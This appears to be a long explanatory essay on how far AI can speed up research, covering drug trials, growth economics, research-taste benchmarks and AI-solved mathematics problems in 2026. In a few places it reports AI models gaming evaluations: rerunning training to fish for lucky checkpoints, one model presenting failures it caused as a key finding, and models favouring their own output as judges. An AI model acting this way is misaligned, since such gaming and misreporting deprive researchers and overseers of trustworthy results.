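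We would expect a growing backlog if thinking and experiments can't easily replace each other, but we can't estimate σ from the backlog alone. Scientists with more hypotheses may be choosing better ones to test, and each experiment may then teach them more even as the queue grows. To estimate σ, researchers would need to know how many experiments each laboratory ran and how many useful findings it produced, before and after it adopted AI.

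Today's scientists also use AI mainly for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The surveys therefore describe what happens when AI helps with part of the thinking. AI that could design whole research programmes and direct the people or robots carrying them out might have a larger effect.

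### A drug from idea to use

An imaginary drug for a chronic disease shows where extra thinking would help. The drug takes 11 years to reach patients. The times in the table are illustrative round numbers that reflect Amodei's observation that cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human experiments often take years.

| Step | What sets the pace | Years today | With unlimited thinking | With robots and faster trials as well |
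|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design molecules | Thinking | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the molecules and test them on cells | Skilled hands, equipment, cell growth | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test the best ones on animals | Biology | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run trials on people | Biology, recruitment, law | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Wait for regulators to decide | Law | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 11 | 9 | 6 |

AI could do nearly all the work of the first step on a computer. In the cell tests, thinking reduces the number of rounds and robots shorten each round by working overnight, but neither makes cells divide faster. Testing whether a drug prevents relapses over two years requires some patients to take it for two years. A trial can still finish sooner if patients enroll quickly or regulators let one stage begin before the previous one ends, but that depends on hospitals and governments.

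Unlimited thinking alone saves only two years out of 11. But the table covers a single drug that works, and most of the benefit from better thinking may come from avoiding drugs that don't. Suppose one in ten drugs entering human trials succeeds. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many useful drugs, even if each drug took just as long to develop.

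Whether AI could choose that well depends on how predictable the failures are. If existing data contain warnings that people overlook, more thinking will find them. If a drug fails because of something biologists have never measured in humans, the trial may be the only way to find out.

Products that don't need human trials have other slow steps. Engineers have to charge and discharge a new battery material many times to see how it ages, and manufacturers have to learn to make it cheaply.

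### Simulations, better experiments and robots

Experiments become less of a limit when simulations replace some of them, better design gets more information from each one, and robots carry out more of them. Each of these effectively raises K in the formula, and the gain is large when thinking is plentiful. Suppose σ is 0.5 and laboratories can run 4.2 times as many experiments, the ratio of a 168-hour week to a 40-hour one. Without extra thinking, research effort rises only 1.6-fold. If thinking has already risen a thousandfold, research effort rises from 2 times today's level to 8.4 times.

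Simulation already works well for some problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised scientific models for tasks from designing materials to forecasting the weather. Scientists use these models mainly for prediction and generating data, while general chatbots help with analysis, code and writing. But developers need experimental results to train such models, and Hall reports that these results become harder to get as experiments grow larger or more complex.

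Thinking should replace experiments more easily in AI research than in biology, so σ is probably higher for AI research. An experiment on a neural network is a calculation whose rules are fully known. Davidson points out that enough AI researchers could, in principle, do that calculation in their heads, though extremely inefficiently. Nobody could do the same for a living cell, because biologists don't know all the rules it follows.

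When results are clear, better experimental design can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, but if researchers can find tests that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, they need only ten. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI could help with this, even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, by comparing far more earlier results with far more hypotheses than one person can. It does not measure how many experiments AI saves.

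Biological results are rarely that clear. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that a biomedical test gives researchers only part of the information they want. If each test removes a tenth of the remaining hypotheses instead of half, getting from 1,000 down to one takes about 66 tests. That is still far fewer than 500, but if the tests have to happen in sequence and each takes a month, they will take more than five years.

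Robot laboratories can run experiments around the clock and record every step. But James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that physical ones can automate only a limited range of work, mostly some chemistry experiments. Animal experiments are much harder to automate. Existing robot laboratories can also be too expensive for many scientists, and robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software doesn't.

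Zitnik reports that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories later confirmed. But the evidence that AI can carry out the full cycle of proposing a hypothesis, testing it and using the result to form a better one still comes largely from isolated examples. These examples show that AI can take part in experimental science, but not that it speeds up a whole field.

AI could also direct people in carrying out experiments. If it took over the analysis and planning in every laboratory, the world's roughly ten million researchers could spend nearly all their time on experiments. This would be a one-time gain, because someone who now spends half the week at the bench could at most double that time. The unwritten skills described in the previous section would also limit who could do which experiment.

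### The slowest essential step

Research involves many more than two kinds of work, and economists have extended the argument about substitution to long lists of tasks. Charles Jones, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, he says, but its user is not 100 million times as productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). He explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

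Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this for the US economy. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. Even if AI became infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, output would rise only 3.6-fold.

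These calculations cover a single moment and hold the other tasks fixed. In practice, many people would move from the automated work to the tasks that still needed them, which would raise output further. The results are also very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, automating all cognitive work would more than triple output.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

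The measurements behind this are rough. They rely on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method the paper calls "heroic". The paper finds that, across American business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

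In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a harsher kind of weak link, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of all the others. If an experiment has ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole experiment works only 35% of the time. Making nine of the steps perfect raises this to 90%, and any further gain has to come from the tenth.

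Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can concentrate on whatever machines can't do. A scientist who no longer has to write the analysis code can take more care over the tissue samples. The remaining human steps therefore improve as AI takes over the others, and automating one task changes the value of automating the next. This makes the share of a scientist's tasks that AI can do a poor guide to how much faster the science will go. The speedup depends more on which tasks remain and how much better people can do them with the extra time.

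Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek reply to the weak-link argument in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They calculate that growth would become explosive if AI automated 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research would contribute about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to hardware research have diminished so slowly.

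Those figures assume that σ between tasks is 1, which rules out weak links. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that such bottlenecks matter. When σ is below 1, each addition to the AI workforce raises output by less than the last, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". They argue that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. But they warn that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth.

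Jones and Tonetti's formula shows how this could work. With σ at 0.3, output rises by about 35% each time the share of tasks that still need people halves. If a halving takes ten years, this adds about 3% a year to growth. If it takes one year, output grows by about 35% a year, even though σ is the same. Their history of American business supports the emphasis on new tasks. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

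The two groups of economists agree that growth can explode if AI eventually automates everything. They differ mainly over how fast it will automate the remaining tasks. Historical data are a weak guide to that speed, because earlier machines automated particular tasks, while AI researchers might work out how to automate the rest.

Automation can remove work from an experiment more easily than it can remove waiting. To shorten a two-year drug trial, researchers need an earlier measurement that predicts how patients will be doing after two years, such as a blood test at one month. AI might find a good candidate for such a test in an afternoon. But unless earlier trials stored suitable blood samples, doctors would still have to follow patients for two years to find out whether the test's predictions are right.

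## Choosing problems and checking results

When an experiment takes two years, choosing the right one matters a great deal. A benchmark comes with a problem and a rule for marking the answers, but researchers have to find both themselves, and they can be wrong about either for years.

This is one reason AI's scores can overstate its research output. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. On the project's scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's performance alone and 100% was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring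 criteria, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks for AI research mainly cover software engineering and leave out how researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue.

### What taste is worth

Research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, raises the value of each experiment. For a chemist, finding the right catalyst in ten experiments instead of twenty has about the same effect as doubling the laboratory's capacity.

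Good taste therefore has the same effect as a larger K in the last section's formula, where K is the supply of everything research needs besides thinking. If σ is 0.5 and the amount of thinking has already grown a thousandfold, more thinking adds almost nothing to research effort, but doubling the value of every experiment almost doubles it. An AI population with plenty of thinking and too few laboratories would gain more from better taste than from any number of extra copies of its members.

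### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared the taste of AI models with that of human experts. They wrote eight new AI research problems and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them. In an example problem they published but did not use, the task is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages.

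The work was split between two roles to separate taste from programming skill. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, described experiments in words. A "Coder", always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each Researcher could use one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, for 40 hours within a total of 120.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. Twenty models then had six attempts at each problem. The main measure was the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing time and the model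 needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and every three months since then.

Final scores improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, they doubled every 14.6 months, and the pace did not increase after December 2025. Recent models may mainly have become faster at reaching good answers without finding much better ones, which would explain both trends.

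Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by novelty. Weaker attempts mostly tuned a standard recipe, and stronger ones mostly combined published methods. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed the structure of one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so TasteVal mostly measures skill at searching among known methods.

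The experts were still better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, they first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

In ordinary research, nobody supplies a reliable score after each experiment, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems that hid the scoring rule. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt the harder versions and might also have done worse on them.

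### What TasteVal does to forecasts

Forecasters previously had to guess how fast AI's research taste would improve. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might progress once it can do all the programming. The model's estimated chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of progress faster than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. Its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

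They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that it applies to research on far larger systems. It also assumes that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 9%, while the feedback loop needs about 15% per point to sustain itself. Their estimate leaves out taste. On TasteVal, the multiplier now doubles every 4.6 index points, so each point makes experiments about 15% more productive.

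If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, adding this effect would make the loop self-sustaining for most values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, the loop would be self-sustaining only for values in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. The forecast therefore depends on whether research still needs people for anything, including the choices that TasteVal left out.

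### When nobody supplies the mark scheme

Opus 4.8 came close to the expert standard on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84. But it did badly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it research questions without a score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ too much for a model that makes predictions from tables to handle.

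For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed broken machines without help, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. Their starting hypotheses also resembled the human authors' own. They went wrong in deciding what would count as an answer:

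- Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets, many of them made by hand.
- The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".
- Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

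Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI set a narrower task with a known target. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

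Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues had looked for this kind of cheating and found none, perhaps because their agents had no target number to reach. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still couldn't match it, so some of the difficulty is in carrying out an idea rather than having one.

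Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's regular work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models of October met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

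Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

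Work that meets 65% of the requirements saves less than 65% of the labour, because somebody has to find out which parts are wrong. Finding a mistake in how the experiment was set up can take longer than the original task.

### Finding ideas or telling which are good

AI researchers disagree about which part of this work is harder. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them at AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Many thought AI lacked creativity. But two thought the bottleneck was validation, because a model can easily produce thousands of ideas and the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad.

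The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before all the models discussed above existed, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Still, the answer to the question affects what a large AI population could achieve.

Suppose one idea in a hundred is good and a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year. An AI reviewer screens the ideas first and approves 90% of the good ones. The table shows the effect of more ideas, a stricter reviewer, or both.

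| Ideas per year | Bad ideas the reviewer approves | Ideas tested | Good ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 19 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 48 |

Having ten times as many ideas does not by itself lead to more good ones being found, because the laboratory is already at capacity. The extra ideas only lengthen the kind of backlog that scientists now report. A better reviewer alone saves most of the laboratory's time but finds only one more good idea. With both changes, the laboratory finds six times as many good ideas.

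In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents asked another copy of their model to review each draft of their papers, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It also raised many of the objections that human graders later made. This suggests that models judge research better than they produce it. If so, developers could use the reviews to train better AI researchers. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

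The agents also made poor use of the criticism. The reviews listed fatal flaws, such as handpicked data, among many small complaints, and the agents treated them all alike. They needed to start again with better data, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. The human experts were much better at deciding which objections mattered most, which is a separate skill from finding them.

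### From code to use

In software, a large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, in work that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's formula gives one possible explanation. If writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, releases speed up by about 30%. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree that it is ready. This is only an illustration, since the 2.8 comes from the largest increase found, 180%, rather than the average.

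*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't mostly junk. But developers told to double their output can split the same work into more pull requests, and some of the changes the firm kept may have been unnecessary.

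Anthropic reports even larger increases in its own work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures come from the company that sells Claude, but it calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The median estimate among its research staff was a fourfold rise in output. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

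The company also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and showed models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

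Anthropic picked those moments because the person had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the person's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both win rates hold in general, a model would win more than half of all decisions only if the researcher chose badly in more than two thirds of them. The choice of judge is another weakness, because models preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch's November test.

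### Is the gap temporary?

Choosing problems and checking results are also tasks, and AI may learn them as it learned programming. Anthropic suggests that research taste could be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. TasteVal's three-month doubling is the best evidence for this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

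Models have improved at predicting results more slowly than you would expect from the TasteVal multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. So far, models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current pace, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

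Anthropic also argues that AI can greatly speed up research even if it lacks good taste. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so people could set directions while Claude does the rest. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5% and everything else takes no time, research goes 20 times as fast. But people currently have to check results too. If checking results and setting directions together make up 30% of the work, research can go at most 3.3 times as fast.

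The opposing argument is that models learn well only when they get quick feedback on whether they were right. TasteVal usually gives a score within ten minutes. Nobody can score a new research direction that fast, because its value depends on what other people build on it. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that "there's no way you can predict" that an idea will shift a paradigm before it does. The student added that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical.

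Developers could avoid some of the waiting by training models on old research whose outcome is now known. That record is large, but it mostly covers projects that people chose to pursue and publish, so models could learn little from it about the directions people rejected. Slow feedback also limits people, who rarely see the full results of more than a few of their own choices, so it gives little reason to think that AI can't match human taste. It is a better reason to doubt that AI could quickly go far beyond human taste, because a million copies would have to wait just as long to learn whether a new kind of idea had worked.

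The two arguments predict different things. If the gap is temporary, agents should start to produce acceptable papers in tests like that of Kirgis and colleagues within a few generations of models, and software releases and downloads should catch up with coding activity. Biology should benefit soon after computer science, with extra delay only for the time its experiments take. If judgement needs slow feedback, models will keep getting better at choosing experiments that can be scored quickly, but will improve more slowly at choosing problems. AI's lead would then be largest in fields with fast and reliable checks, such as mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof.

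Researchers could test this sooner by repeating the hidden-score version of TasteVal with each new model. Opus 4.5 kept 40% of its multiplier without the scoring rule, and Opus 5.0, a much stronger model, kept 49%. Both figures are so uncertain that the true share could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

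## Mathematics in 2026: a field that AI outpaced

A computer can check a mathematical proof without an experiment, and during 2026 AI systems began to settle open problems faster than the world's mathematicians ever had. Mathematics is therefore the first field where we can compare AI's output with that of a whole profession instead of its best members.

### Counting solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, made this comparison with a simple count. The author, Damon Binder, researches AI risk at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the top 100 fell. That is more than fell from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for one year was four. Over those 34 years mathematicians resolved fewer than one such problem a year on average. The recent pace is equivalent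 to 64 a year, about 70 times as fast.

*Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) reports that 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, seven by people working without AI and 88 by AI systems or people working with AI. It estimates that the last six months brought about 25 years of ordinary progress, or 50 times the usual speed. If mathematics followed the ideas production function with λ at 0.75, that speed-up would take more than 180 times the usual research effort.

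Famous problems have usually resisted many people, so ranking problems by mentions should make it hard for AI to look good by solving only easy ones. AI also did about as well at the top of the list as further down. Subtracting the 32 from the 95 leaves about 63 solved among the other 200 problems, which is also 32%, though the two counts cover slightly different periods. But difficulty isn't the only reason papers mention a problem often, and some problems are famous merely because they are easy to state.

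Binder found no sign that AI's success depended on counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI's results in the top 300 and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Relying on them would be a concern because a general proof usually needs more insight. A claim about all whole numbers, for example, fails if it is wrong for one of them, and a computer may find that number by brute search.

The largest single batch of results came from OpenAI on 6 October 2026, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined it a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI listed 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Counterexamples made up 21%, close to Binder's figure. The 372 included 90 of the problems in *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking by importance from the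 website ProofAtlas. ProofAtlas has several AI models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more, rather than counting mentions. The ranking could reflect the models' prejudices, but it gives a similar picture using a different method.

These results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result.

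### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are well understood. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

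Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value as tightly as possible. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate of that number is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million.

In August 2026 Anthropic's staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents and produced 31 million tokens. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related bound. Anthropic says Claude was sceptical of its own finding at first and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. But James Maynard, a mathematician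 at Oxford, told the magazine that the problem Claude did solve had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis after working on it with Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts this repeated, expert-guided effort with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is therefore joint work, and we can't tell how far Claude would have got without him. The August attempt is a poor guide because it lasted less than two days.

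Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The certificate rests on four checks:

1. Mathlib already contained a precise statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory and in Lean had examined.
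2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

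### Two problems in optimization

Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming, which means finding the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. A farmer, for example, might want the cheapest mix of feeds that gives a herd enough protein and energy. The permitted mixes form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and if a best mix exists, there is usually one at a corner. The simplex method, which engineers have used since the early days of the subject, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it can't do better.

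Huiberts explains that Warren Hirsch asked how long such a walk has to be, and suggested that n − d edges are always enough to get between any two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needs about 5% more than n − d edges. That left a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, always gives enough edges. Some researchers expected it to be true and others expected it to be false, but most weren't confident either way.

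OpenAI's model proved it false. For any polynomial, there is a shape with two corners further apart than the polynomial allows. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't always finish in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm.

The result has little direct practical use. Huiberts relays an AI's estimate that the smallest shape in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Practical versions of the simplex method also use tricks that the conjecture ignores, such as very slightly changing the constraints. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that the method runs in polynomial time with that trick. Together, their theorem and the new one prove that the trick makes the method faster. In this small case, people used an AI result to learn something about their own tools within days.

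The other problem was to find an algorithm. Since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, it has been possible to solve linear programs in a number of steps that is polynomial in n, d and L, where L is the number of bits needed to write the data down. The dependence on L is awkward because if the farmer records prices to ten decimal places instead of two, the algorithm may need more steps, as well as more work in each step. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on n and d.

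The mathematician Stephen Smale included this question in a list of problems for the 21st century. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries* (2024) solved the special case in which each constraint involves at most two variables, or each variable appears in at most two constraints. OpenAI's model found a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs.

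These cases allow roughly the comparison that Ngo's (t,n)-AGI makes between an AI and a group of people. Polymath projects are open online collaborations in which mathematicians pool ideas on one problem. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading two of them. The first tried to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010. The second, in 2015 and 2016, tried to prove the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns in collections of sets. Neither succeeded, and OpenAI later released solutions to both problems on the same day.

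The contest was uneven because Polymath volunteers have other jobs and the model could draw on at least ten more years of published mathematics. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the Hirsch proof took or how much its researchers steered the model. But the rest of the field had those ten years too, and nobody else had solved either problem.

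### Where the limits were weak

Checking results was far easier in mathematics than in most sciences. Anthropic notes that mathematicians can need months or years to understand a new result well enough to trust it, while the Lean community needed a day to check 17 million lines. An AI system can use the checker while it works and discard its mistakes before anyone else sees them.

Computer checks can still miss errors, because someone has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that a Lean proof OpenAI published about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to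 the written proof beside it, so the written proof could be wrong even if the Lean proof is sound.

Pure mathematics needs almost no equipment apart from computers, so the amount of thinking can grow without being held up by laboratory work. In the earlier formula with σ at 0.5, unlimited thinking can only double research effort if everything else has half the weight, but can multiply it by 100 if everything else has a weight of 1%. Nobody has measured these weights for mathematics, but a speed-up of 50 or 70 times would be impossible if the field depended on experiments as heavily as biology does.

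Mathematicians also write most of what they know into their papers, because a proof has to convince readers who have never met the author. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. OpenAI's model used the trick to solve two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart".

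Sauer's example supports the idea that AI can escape the burden of knowledge. A human specialist in either problem might never have read that paper, but a model can learn from papers in every field. The Riemann proof draws on even more research, and Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

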